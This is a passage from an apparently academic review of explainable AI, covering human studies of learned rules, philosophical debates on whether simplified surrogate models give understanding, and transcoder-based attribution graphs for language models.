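To examine what makes rules hard to follow, another experiment in the same paper gave 78 students short programs that defined family relations under meaningless names such as "p". Students who recognised the relation did better. On "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. The definition of "ancestor" has no more rules than that of "grandparent", but it refers to itself. Only 32 students named "ancestor" correctly, compared with 50 for "grandparent". The number of rules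 or leaves is therefore an imperfect guide to whether people will understand a surrogate.

Adding an intermediate concept for "parent" shortened the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. But this raised scores only in the hardest version of the task, and the evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.09).

The type of symbolic model also matters. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 comparison by Huysmans and others in which people answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others, people described classes three times as accurately from an unordered set of rules as from an ordered list, where a reader has to consider the earlier rules before applying a later one.

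### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues found that correct rules can also do harm. They taught people the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

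Ai and colleagues compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. Both groups learned what a pair is, practised on nine positions and found out which moves were right. One group also saw explanations of the program's rules in words and pictures. Everyone took a test of 15 positions before and after the training.

| Moves needed to win | Learned rule | Result for the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|
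| One | Make the winning move | No better than the group without them |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than the group without them (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it, a win in two is available | Worse than before the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues report p-values here rather than effect sizes, so the sizes of the benefit and the harm are unclear. They explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits.

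One limit concerns learning the rules. Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone who searches through possible sets of rules. Each rule follows one of m templates and has up to 1 + j slots, each of which can hold any of p concepts, so the number of possible sets of n rules is

(m × p^(1+j))ⁿ.

In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible combinations by 32. Two rules allow about a thousand combinations, four allow about a million, and the seven rules for winning in three moves allow about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues used people's written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that the online participants could learn at most two rules and a group of university students at most four. They suggest that people who try to learn more than this learn only part of the strategy, which can be worse than learning none of it.

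The other limit is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than working out the answer without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person has to process. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because the player still has to look for the winning move. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort, because the player can count pairs instead of looking ahead.

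The window fits the results, but the experiment did not test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on learning from participants in the same experiment. They also restricted the comparison to people with middling scores on the first test. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

Even on positions where the explanations improved people's play, few could describe the strategy. Among online participants' written answers about winning in two moves, 2 of 37 were of high quality in the group with explanations, compared with 1 of 33 in the group without. The crane operators, similarly, could control a load but not say how. A test that only asks people to repeat an explanation could miss some of what they learned from it.

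If people struggle because they have to learn too much at once, dividing up the material should help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) reports that people understood concepts better when taught them in order of increasing complexity, and that they rediscovered a strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones. When they also saw machine-learned explanations, they adapted their strategies in ways that improved their performance. Shapiro's small trees for a chess ending divided up the material similarly.

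### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game experiment, researchers had to translate the program's rules into plain language by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. A learning program produced logical rules for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Some language models interpreted the rules, and two others turned the interpretations into explanations. Those two and a third model, which had written none of the explanations, then scored them. The researchers chose the final explanations from the top-scoring quarter after checking them for errors.

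The strategy was to choose the test that splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. With eight possible faults, a test that separates them four and four gives one bit of information whatever the outcome. A test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. People scored more points for more informative tests, first on circuits and then on the related problems of finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

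Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), so neither kind of explanation met Michie's criterion.

Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first trial. On circuits, those given the expert's explanations outperformed those given none by 1.08 standard deviations and those given the language models' explanations by 0.97 standard deviations. The language models' explanations gave no detectable advantage over having none (p = 0.75). These results only justify further research, because the researchers divided the groups this way after finding no overall effect, and the three smaller groups averaged fewer than 20 people.

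Language models used as judges had rated the automated explanations above the handwritten templates from earlier experiments, including the Island Game. They gave higher ratings for context and detail, whereas the expert's explanations were brief and focused on the main rule. High ratings from language models are therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help people. The automated explanations came from models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. Newer models might well do better, especially if researchers select explanations by how much people learn from them.

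### From learned rules to surrogates

In all these experiments, the programs learned their rules from examples or by playing games. They involved no neural network to explain, and the rules described the task correctly. The results therefore concern whether people can learn from symbolic explanations, not whether surrogates help them understand a network. People can misread a surrogate's explanation, and the explanation can also misrepresent the network.

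A simple calculation shows how these errors combine. Suppose a loan officer uses a tree with fidelity F to predict whether the network will grant or refuse a loan, and applies the tree correctly a fraction a of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the officer predicts the network correctly with probability

aF + (1 − a)(1 − F).

The second term covers cases in which the officer misreads the tree and the tree is also wrong, so the two errors cancel. The bank's tree has 92% fidelity, so an officer who reads it correctly 95% of the time predicts the network's output correctly in 87.8% of cases. A larger tree might have 98% fidelity, but if the officer reads it correctly only 85% of the time, the figure falls to 83.6%. An analyst who chose between the trees on fidelity alone would pick the larger one, which helps the officer less.

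Only a few studies have directly tested whether people reason better with a symbolic explanation. Students in a study by Ribeiro and colleagues usually predicted a program's answers better with LIME's explanations. In Sokol and Flach's small pilot study, participants did better with surrogate trees than with LIME.

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Osbert Bastani, Carolyn Kim and Hamsa Bastani extracted decision trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. In their user study, the trees were at least as interpretable as the alternatives tested. This result helps an analyst choose between readable models, but a reader who understands a tree perfectly can still be wrong about the forest wherever the two make different predictions.

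Muggleton and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, which tested people's understanding of a system after showing them examples of what it did. Explaining why the system had acted as it did improved their understanding and increased their trust. But an unfaithful surrogate could also increase trust, so a study of surrogates needs to check people's predictions against the predictor's actual answers.

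### Explanation as an exchange

Specialists can also judge an explanation by comparing it with what they know. Baskar and colleagues discuss a system that diagnoses Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Neural networks estimate the probability of features such as an enlarged heart, and a decision tree combines these estimates into a diagnosis. The explanation is the path through the tree. The tree makes the diagnosis itself, so it is not a surrogate. Its predictions were about as good as those of a single neural network that worked directly from the images.

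A radiologist assessed the system's predictions and explanations for 30 images.

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure about prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The radiologist considered 21 predictions correct, but the explanations for 4 of them were incomplete or incorrect. A count of correct diagnoses would not have shown these problems.

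In one case, the system ruled out Covid partly because it estimated a low probability of a cloudy area in the lungs. The radiologist objected that there was one in the upper right lung. The tree had accurately shown the estimate it used, so the mistake probably came from the network that examined the image. The tree couldn't explain why that network had missed the cloudy area. With a surrogate, the radiologist would also have had to consider whether the predictor had used this reason at all.

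Baskar and colleagues propose to define intelligibility by exchanges like these. Two parties, either of which may be a person or a machine, send each other predictions with explanations. Each can respond in one of four ways:

- ratify, by agreeing with both the prediction and the explanation
- refute, by disagreeing while keeping its own view
- revise, by changing its own view to agree
- reject, by dismissing what it received

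An exchange is intelligible to the person if the person ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if the same is true of the machine. By this definition, only the 17 X-ray explanations that the radiologist ratified were intelligible. The 11 that the radiologist refuted don't count, because a refutation alone doesn't show whether someone understood the explanation and disagreed or failed to follow it. This seems too strict for the cloudy lung, where the radiologist's objection shows that they clearly understood the explanation.

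The definition is also too lenient in some cases. A person can ratify a surrogate's explanation because it is plausible, even if the network's prediction had a different basis. Baskar and colleagues also assume that a person who revises their view to agree with the machine has improved, which is true only if the machine was right. Michie's test avoids this problem by measuring the person's performance.

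The strongest example of a two-way exchange is PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results using rules. When a pathologist disagreed with an interpretation or the rules behind it, they supplied a correction and the system changed its rules. PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in about 120 working days, although the pathologist had no programming experience. It gave the right interpretation for the right reasons about 92% of the time and handled around 500 reports a day. A later commercial system of the same kind was used until October 2022, by which time it was interpreting about 8,000 reports a day.

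The corrections worked because the pathologist read the same rules that produced the interpretations. But if a loan officer corrects a rule in the bank's surrogate tree, the network keeps making the same decisions until someone retrains or overrules it. Networks can use human knowledge in other ways. In drug-design experiments that Baskar and colleagues describe, giving one type of neural network chemists' knowledge in logical form improved its predictions on 71 of 73 data sets, though the chemists still couldn't read the resulting models.

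## Can a simplification that is partly false still give understanding?

The rules in those teaching experiments accurately described the task people were learning. But a surrogate usually describes its predictor wrongly in some cases, because a small tree or formula can't reproduce everything a large network does. Some philosophers of science argue that a surrogate may still explain the network, since scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false.

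A common example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n (R is a constant). The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but the law still explains why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air, because what it leaves out hardly matters to the balloon. Perhaps a tree can explain a network in the same way.

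### Signs of a useful falsehood

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this comparison to answer the "rationalization objection". Critics point out that a surrogate computes a different function from the predictor and sometimes gives different answers. They conclude that it offers only a rationalisation, which leads people to think they understand the predictor when they don't. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the gas law has the same two features. It misdescribes how molecules behave, and its predictions are only roughly right, yet students who learn it come to understand something about gases.

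According to Fleisher, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might use it to work out whether asking for a smaller amount would have helped. Understanding comes in degrees, so an explanation can provide some understanding without being completely accurate.

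Not every false model helps. Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisations, which are deliberate misrepresentations in a model, and treats them as evidence that a successful model is idealised rather than just mistaken. First, an idealisation can make the model simpler and so easier to understand. Second, it can show what doesn't matter. When physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, knowing this is false, they signal that those forces make little difference to the pressure. Third, it can focus attention on one causal pattern by removing others that do matter.

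Fleisher's example of focusing is a model of vampire bats. A bat that fails to feed one night may get regurgitated blood from another, which is puzzling because sharing food seems to help a competitor. Biologists model this as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. Sexual reproduction and finite population size affect how traits spread in real bats, but leaving them out makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

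Fleisher argues that LIME has all three benefits. Its formulas are simple, and they show which attributes are unimportant by leaving them out. They also focus on small changes to one case, the changes an applicant is most likely to be able to make. In one of Fleisher's examples, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. LIME's formula revealed this fault even though the program didn't use that formula to calculate its answers.

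However, an omission means opposite things in flagging and focusing. Readers should infer that molecular forces hardly matter when physicists leave them out, but they should not infer the same about sexual reproduction when biologists leave it out. Experts can tell these two kinds of omission apart, but an attribute could be missing from LIME's formula for either reason. Suppose a network relies equally on eight attributes of an application and the analyst asks LIME for only five. LIME leaves out the other three because of the analyst's limit, and an applicant may wrongly conclude that they are irrelevant.

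Fleisher argues only that surrogates can provide understanding, and admits that successful uses may be rare now. Different methods often differ in which attributes they rank as most important, and some are easy to manipulate. Fleisher thinks people should judge a surrogate by the same standards as a scientific model, including how well it predicts.

### Surrogates as toy models

Páez defends surrogates differently, by comparing the simplest trees and rule lists to toy models. Toy models are extremely simple models that give scientists a basic grasp of something complicated. For example, the Lotka–Volterra model represents how predator and prey populations rise and fall with just two equations.

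Páez nevertheless denies that "toy surrogate models" are idealisations in either of the usual senses. A Galilean idealisation is a temporary simplification that scientists hope to remove once they have better mathematics or faster computers. Nobody plans to remove a surrogate's simplifications, because a tree with all the network's detail would be as hard to understand as the network. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the true causes that make a difference. Páez argues that surrogates can't meet this standard, because learning programs can produce many equally accurate surrogates that use different attributes.

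This conflicts with Fleisher's defence, which assumes that a good surrogate can identify what makes no difference. Fleisher's main example is LIME, a local method, whereas Páez thinks local methods can't provide understanding on their own. Someone who knows only why the network refused one applicant doesn't know in general how it responds to others.

Páez instead describes toy surrogates as "epistemic tools", which are valuable for what they help people do. Someone understands a network if they can recognise its main attributes, work out how these affect its output and correctly answer questions about what would happen if those attributes changed. The surrogate has to approximate the network reasonably well, but it doesn't have to work in the same way. Studies also have to show that its intended users can interpret it.

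This lets researchers test understanding, but the result depends on the questions they ask. In the example of the tree that used housing to imitate a network that used savings, an applicant who learned the tree could predict 95% of the network's ordinary decisions and would seem to understand it. But they would fail if asked what happens when someone buys a home and keeps the same savings.

Two of Páez's three main examples are not surrogates in the strict sense. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and did as well as random forests trained on 64 attributes. But its designers fitted it to court records rather than to the forests' predictions, so it could replace a forest without explaining how the forest works. It is closer to a scientific toy model, which describes the same part of the world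 as the full theory.

### Knowing what the model leaves out

Physicists can use the gas law safely because they know how far wrong it is. The virial equation, which they can derive from the physics of molecules, adds a series of corrections to it:

PV/(nRT) = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here v is the volume per mole (a fixed number of molecules), and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. The term B/v reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, and C/v² reflects interactions among three. As the pressure falls, v grows and the corrections shrink towards zero, which leaves the ideal gas law. At room temperature, carbon dioxide's volume is about half a per cent less than the law predicts at atmospheric pressure, and more than a quarter less at 50 atmospheres. A physicist can calculate when the forces between molecules start to matter and switch to a better equation.

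In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the simplification. Both models are false, but the Dutch model's distortion affected the answer people wanted from it.

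Sullivan therefore proposes several tests for whether a surrogate distorts only details that make no difference. The table applies them to the tree that used housing.

| Test | What it requires | Result for the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The surrogate and the network give the same answer for every input | Fails on 5% of applications |
| Probabilistic map | The probability that their answers match is above a chosen threshold | Passes if the threshold is below 95% |
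| Elimination | Removing attributes that the surrogate treats as irrelevant never changes the network's decision | Fails, because the tree ignores savings |

The probabilistic test may be enough to find faults in a network, but an applicant who is refused wants the actual reason, not a probable one. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to pass both the map and elimination tests. The elimination test alone would be too easy to pass, since a surrogate could do so by listing every attribute as relevant.

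LIME fails the map test, and so does SHAP, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the attributes. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the elimination test to either. But in 2020 researchers kept both methods from revealing the attribute that mattered most to a classifier, which suggests that neither would reliably pass that test. Sullivan concludes from such published results that these methods often fail as idealisations, at least by the standard that the gas law meets.

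The elimination test is also hard to carry out. The bank's network needs an income for every applicant, so an analyst can't remove income and has to substitute a different value. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) show in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the result can depend heavily on the substitute. If an analyst tests an image network by painting parts of a picture grey, the parts that were already grey seem to have no effect. If the analyst blurs the picture instead, only fine texture seems to matter, not colour. An analyst who reports that something makes no difference should therefore also report what they replaced it with.

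### Why a model may be the wrong thing to give people

Mittelstadt and colleagues agree with Fleisher that surrogates resemble scientific models, but they see this as a reason for caution. Engineers can rely on Newtonian physics for most everyday work because they know it breaks down when they need high precision at very large or very small scales. Someone who receives a surrogate likewise needs to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Otherwise, it may mislead them.

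They also argue that a surrogate is more like a kit for making an explanation than an explanation itself. According to the research they review, the explanations people give one another are contrastive, selective and social. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank said no instead of yes. One or two relevant causes are usually enough, and the applicant may want to ask more questions or dispute the answer. An expert can use a surrogate to work out what to tell the applicant, but few applicants could do this themselves.

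Mittelstadt and colleagues favour explaining decisions to the people affected with statements such as "If your income had been £3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan". The bank can check such a statement without a surrogate.

But such a statement is selective. Sullivan points out that someone has to choose which of many possible changes to report, and that the most practical change may not involve the main reason for the decision. If the network relied mostly on an applicant's sex, advice to pay off a debt could be correct and still conceal discrimination. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that people could choose explanations to discourage a challenge.

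### Would stating the limits be enough?

The bank could measure its tree's limits and publish them with the tree. It could report the tree's fidelity for each kind of application and list the attributes it had changed to test whether they mattered.

This would answer much of the objection about unknown limits, but the tree's limits would still be less well understood than the gas law's. The virial equation explains why the law fails at high pressure, so physicists know what kind of conditions to worry about. The bank would know only how well the tree had matched the network in tests, so it would have little basis for predicting how well the two would match on a new kind of applicant.

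More precise measurement also doesn't help the analyst choose between two trees that match the network equally well but give different reasons. Changing one attribute at a time may distinguish them, as it did for savings and housing. The analyst could also rule out one tree in advance, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

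Sullivan suggests that using several imperfect models together may be a solution. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses. An analyst could similarly compare LIME, SHAP and statements about what would have changed the decision. Comparing them may also make deception harder, since an attack designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP. However, an attack designed for SHAP did affect LIME. The analyst would also need a rule for weighing conflicting explanations, and several explanations at once may confuse people. Sullivan thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers checking a model.

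The value of stated limits therefore depends on who reads them. Sullivan attributes much of the gas law's success to users who know enough physics to see where it is false. An analyst who can query the network can similarly find where the tree is wrong, but an applicant who has only the tree cannot.

### From the network to the world

Scientists who train a network to predict a disease often hope that an explanation of the network will reveal something about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that it need not, even if the network always predicts correctly and the explanation describes the network perfectly.

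Scientists usually check the network's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither check compares how the network works with how the phenomenon works. A claim about the causes or mechanism of a disease needs that comparison.

Oh and Jin illustrate this with networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained in 2021 to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on X-rays held back from training. Explanations that highlighted parts of the X-rays showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. To check this, the researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanation was right about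 the networks.

The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had highlighted the markers and cloudy areas in the lungs in the same way, without indicating that only the cloudy areas were signs of disease. People could tell the difference because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

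Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but can't expose a misleading clue that works at every hospital. Patient positioning may be such a clue, since it was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both of the study's data sets. Suppose one network detects disease, another detects positioning, and the two coincide in every available patient. Both networks make the same predictions, so comparing predictions with diagnoses can't show which one has learned about the disease.

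Researchers could tell the networks apart with one X-ray of a sick patient whom staff had positioned like a healthy one. By assumption, no such patient turns up naturally, so they would have to create the case by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's position. They could also look for a ward where staff position everyone identically. Either way, they need to know something about X-rays and disease that they can't learn from the network or its explanation.

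Oh and Jin argue that the gap would remain even if a network relied on no misleading clues and was right about every possible case. Suppose a worker stacks tins in rows, with one in the top row, two in the next and so on. A network could predict the total for n rows perfectly by calculating n(n + 1)/2. A faithful explanation would describe a multiplication and a division by two, but the worker did neither. Another network might add up the rows one at a time, which is closer to how the pile grew. Both networks would pass the checks on reliability and faithfulness, so those checks can't show which network's calculation is closer to what the worker did.

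Scientists can design the network around what they already know, as Cranmer and colleagues did for systems of interacting objects. If nature has the structure they build in, an explanation of the network may describe nature too. But Oh and Jin point out that the scientists supplied this knowledge when they designed the network, so they didn't learn it from the explanation. By the same reasoning, the fact that the dark matter formula outperformed its own network is evidence that the formula predicts well, but not that matter gathers in the way it describes.

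Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how a phenomenon actually works from claims about how it might work. An explanation of a reliable network can suggest a hypothesis of the second kind, but they think scientists need some outside reason to take it seriously, such as existing theory, evidence from a better-understood system or a way to test it on the phenomenon itself. Without such a reason, scientists would have no more grounds for considering a cloudy lung than a laterality marker.

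A surrogate that lists the attributes an accurate network relies on can still help scientists decide what to investigate, because those attributes usually predict the outcome in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its requirements because the purpose is to find hypotheses rather than test them.

Suppose the bank's tree shows that the network penalises people in their first year in a job. An economist might suspect that new employees default more often because employers can easily dismiss them during probation. The economist could test this by comparing default rates between new employees on probation and similar new employees who aren't. If the rates are equal, the hypothesis is probably wrong, even if the tree closely matches the network.

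## Can a readable copy be built from a language model's own layers?

A language model is far harder to imitate than a network that scores loan applications. It takes a text and calculates how likely each token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) is to come next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A decision tree also needs attributes with a fixed meaning, such as income, but the fourth token of a text has no fixed meaning. No tree small enough to read could match a language model on texts in general.

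Researchers replace the model's parts with readable substitutes, much as Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to the separate parts of a graph network. The copy is still too large to read as a whole, but they hope a person can read the few pieces that are active for a particular text.

### Replacing neurons with features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small, ordinary neural network, processes each token's list separately.

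Many of the MLP's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network in superposition represents more features than its lists have numbers, where a feature is a property such as "mentions a dog". The features have to overlap, but most are absent from any given text, so they seldom interfere with one another.

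A transcoder is a surrogate for a single MLP. It takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output, using many more units than the MLP has but only a few at a time. Researchers call these units features too, in the hope that each one matches a feature of the model, and they label them by looking at the texts that activate them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested the method on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

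(error in reproducing the MLP's output) + λ × (penalty for active features).

This is the usual trade-off between accurate imitation and simplicity, but here simplicity means that few features are active at once, though the total can be huge. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The copy had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

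In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature often repeats across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer.

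### How often the full copy matches

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a copy that keeps the original's attention but replaces all its MLPs with transcoders. Their largest copy of an 18-layer research model, with 10 million features, matched the original's most likely next token on about 50% of prompts.

That is much lower than the 92% fidelity of the bank's tree, but the tree had only two possible answers, while the copy had a whole vocabulary. Ameisen and colleagues also made the test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original was at least 80% confident. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the prompts were short and resembled the transcoder's training data, and the original was a small model.

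The disagreements arise partly because errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoder learned from the original's activations, but inside the full copy it receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted. A tree that imitates a neural controller has the same problem when its mistakes lead it into states that were not in its training data.

Other copies have matched their originals more closely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a copy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time, though on a narrower set of prompts designed for that study. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator. The copy's pictures had the same overall composition as the original's but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

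### Making the copy exact on one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy so that it matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt, subtract the transcoder's output at each layer from the real MLP's output, and add the difference to the copy as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the model's activations at their values from that run.

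The corrected copy has perfect fidelity on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. A transcoder that always output zero would also give perfect fidelity, because the error terms would supply the entire output of the layers it replaces. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, since the error terms are specific to it.

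The correction lets researchers break the calculation down into simple contributions. With attention and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a weight. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. The whole input is the sum of such contributions. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that run from the prompt's tokens, through the active features, to the output.

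Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour it explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. The error terms stay in the graph as nodes with no incoming arrows, so readers can see how much the transcoder has missed. On one prompt, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with the cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with separate transcoders.

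Sometimes the error terms hide nearly all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a disguised request for malware, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graph also doesn't explain attention. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but not to anything that distinguished 1945 from the other dates. That part of the calculation depended on attention, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

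### Testing a step in the original

An attribution graph describes the copy, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state Dallas is in, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

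In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features that promote the name of a capital together produced "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features, then changed the corresponding activations in the original model.

| Change made in the original | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
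| Suppress "capital" | Features that promote a capital weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

In the last test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California. The test is good evidence that the original model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although they also found a shortcut that operates alongside it.

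Some of the tests are more informative than others. The Texas features belong to the transcoder, and researchers measure them in the original model by applying the transcoder's weights to the original's activations. Ameisen and colleagues warn that suppressing one feature is therefore almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next. Effects further along the chain are better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's answer. To change the answer, they often have to push a feature well below zero, which is a bigger intervention than removing it.

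The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model more broadly. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The researchers then made the same small changes in the original and the corrected copy. One layer later, the two models' activations had shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). After several layers, the shifts were much less similar. Copies with larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often but, if anything, responded slightly less faithfully to these changes.

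### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong on a calculation that is simple enough to check completely. The original takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. It does this with two neurons for each number x:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists, in which many of the numbers were zero, learned almost exactly these neurons.

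Olah then replaced 5% of the training examples with the same list, which had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The original model treats this list like any other, but the transcoder developed a feature specifically for it. This feature lowers the penalty, because the ordinary solution needs three active features for the list, one for each 1, while a memorised solution needs only one. Olah found that such features appear only when the data contain repetition and the training penalises active features.

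The two solutions agree on the repeated list but differ near it. Suppose the memorising feature calculates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result in all three places. For the list 1, 1, 1, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the first number falls to 0.9 and no other feature responds, the memorising feature gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, whereas the original gives 0.9, 1, 1.

This suggests a remedy, which is to make the transcoder match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. The derivatives show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original, a change to the first number affects only the first output, but with the memorising feature it affects all three. Olah added a penalty for the difference:

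‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²,

where J is the table of all these derivatives. Calculating the whole table would be very expensive in a large model, so the program changes the input in a random direction and compares how the two outputs respond. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. The memorising feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

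Olah calls these results preliminary and sees two obstacles to using the method on real models. A transcoder could match the derivatives with features that have large weights but are barely active and so contribute little to its output. And if a real MLP stores its features in superposition, its derivatives include interference between them, which a good transcoder shouldn't copy.

### A copy that skips a step

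Olah argues that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the original model because it replaces one layer at a time. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further because it can produce a later layer's output from features it read at a much earlier layer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny network that calculates

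(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew how the network worked. In its first layer, two neurons calculate ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), and the other two do the same with c and d.

If a is true and b is false, the first neuron gives 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, the first two neurons both give 0. The second layer's single neuron adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true.

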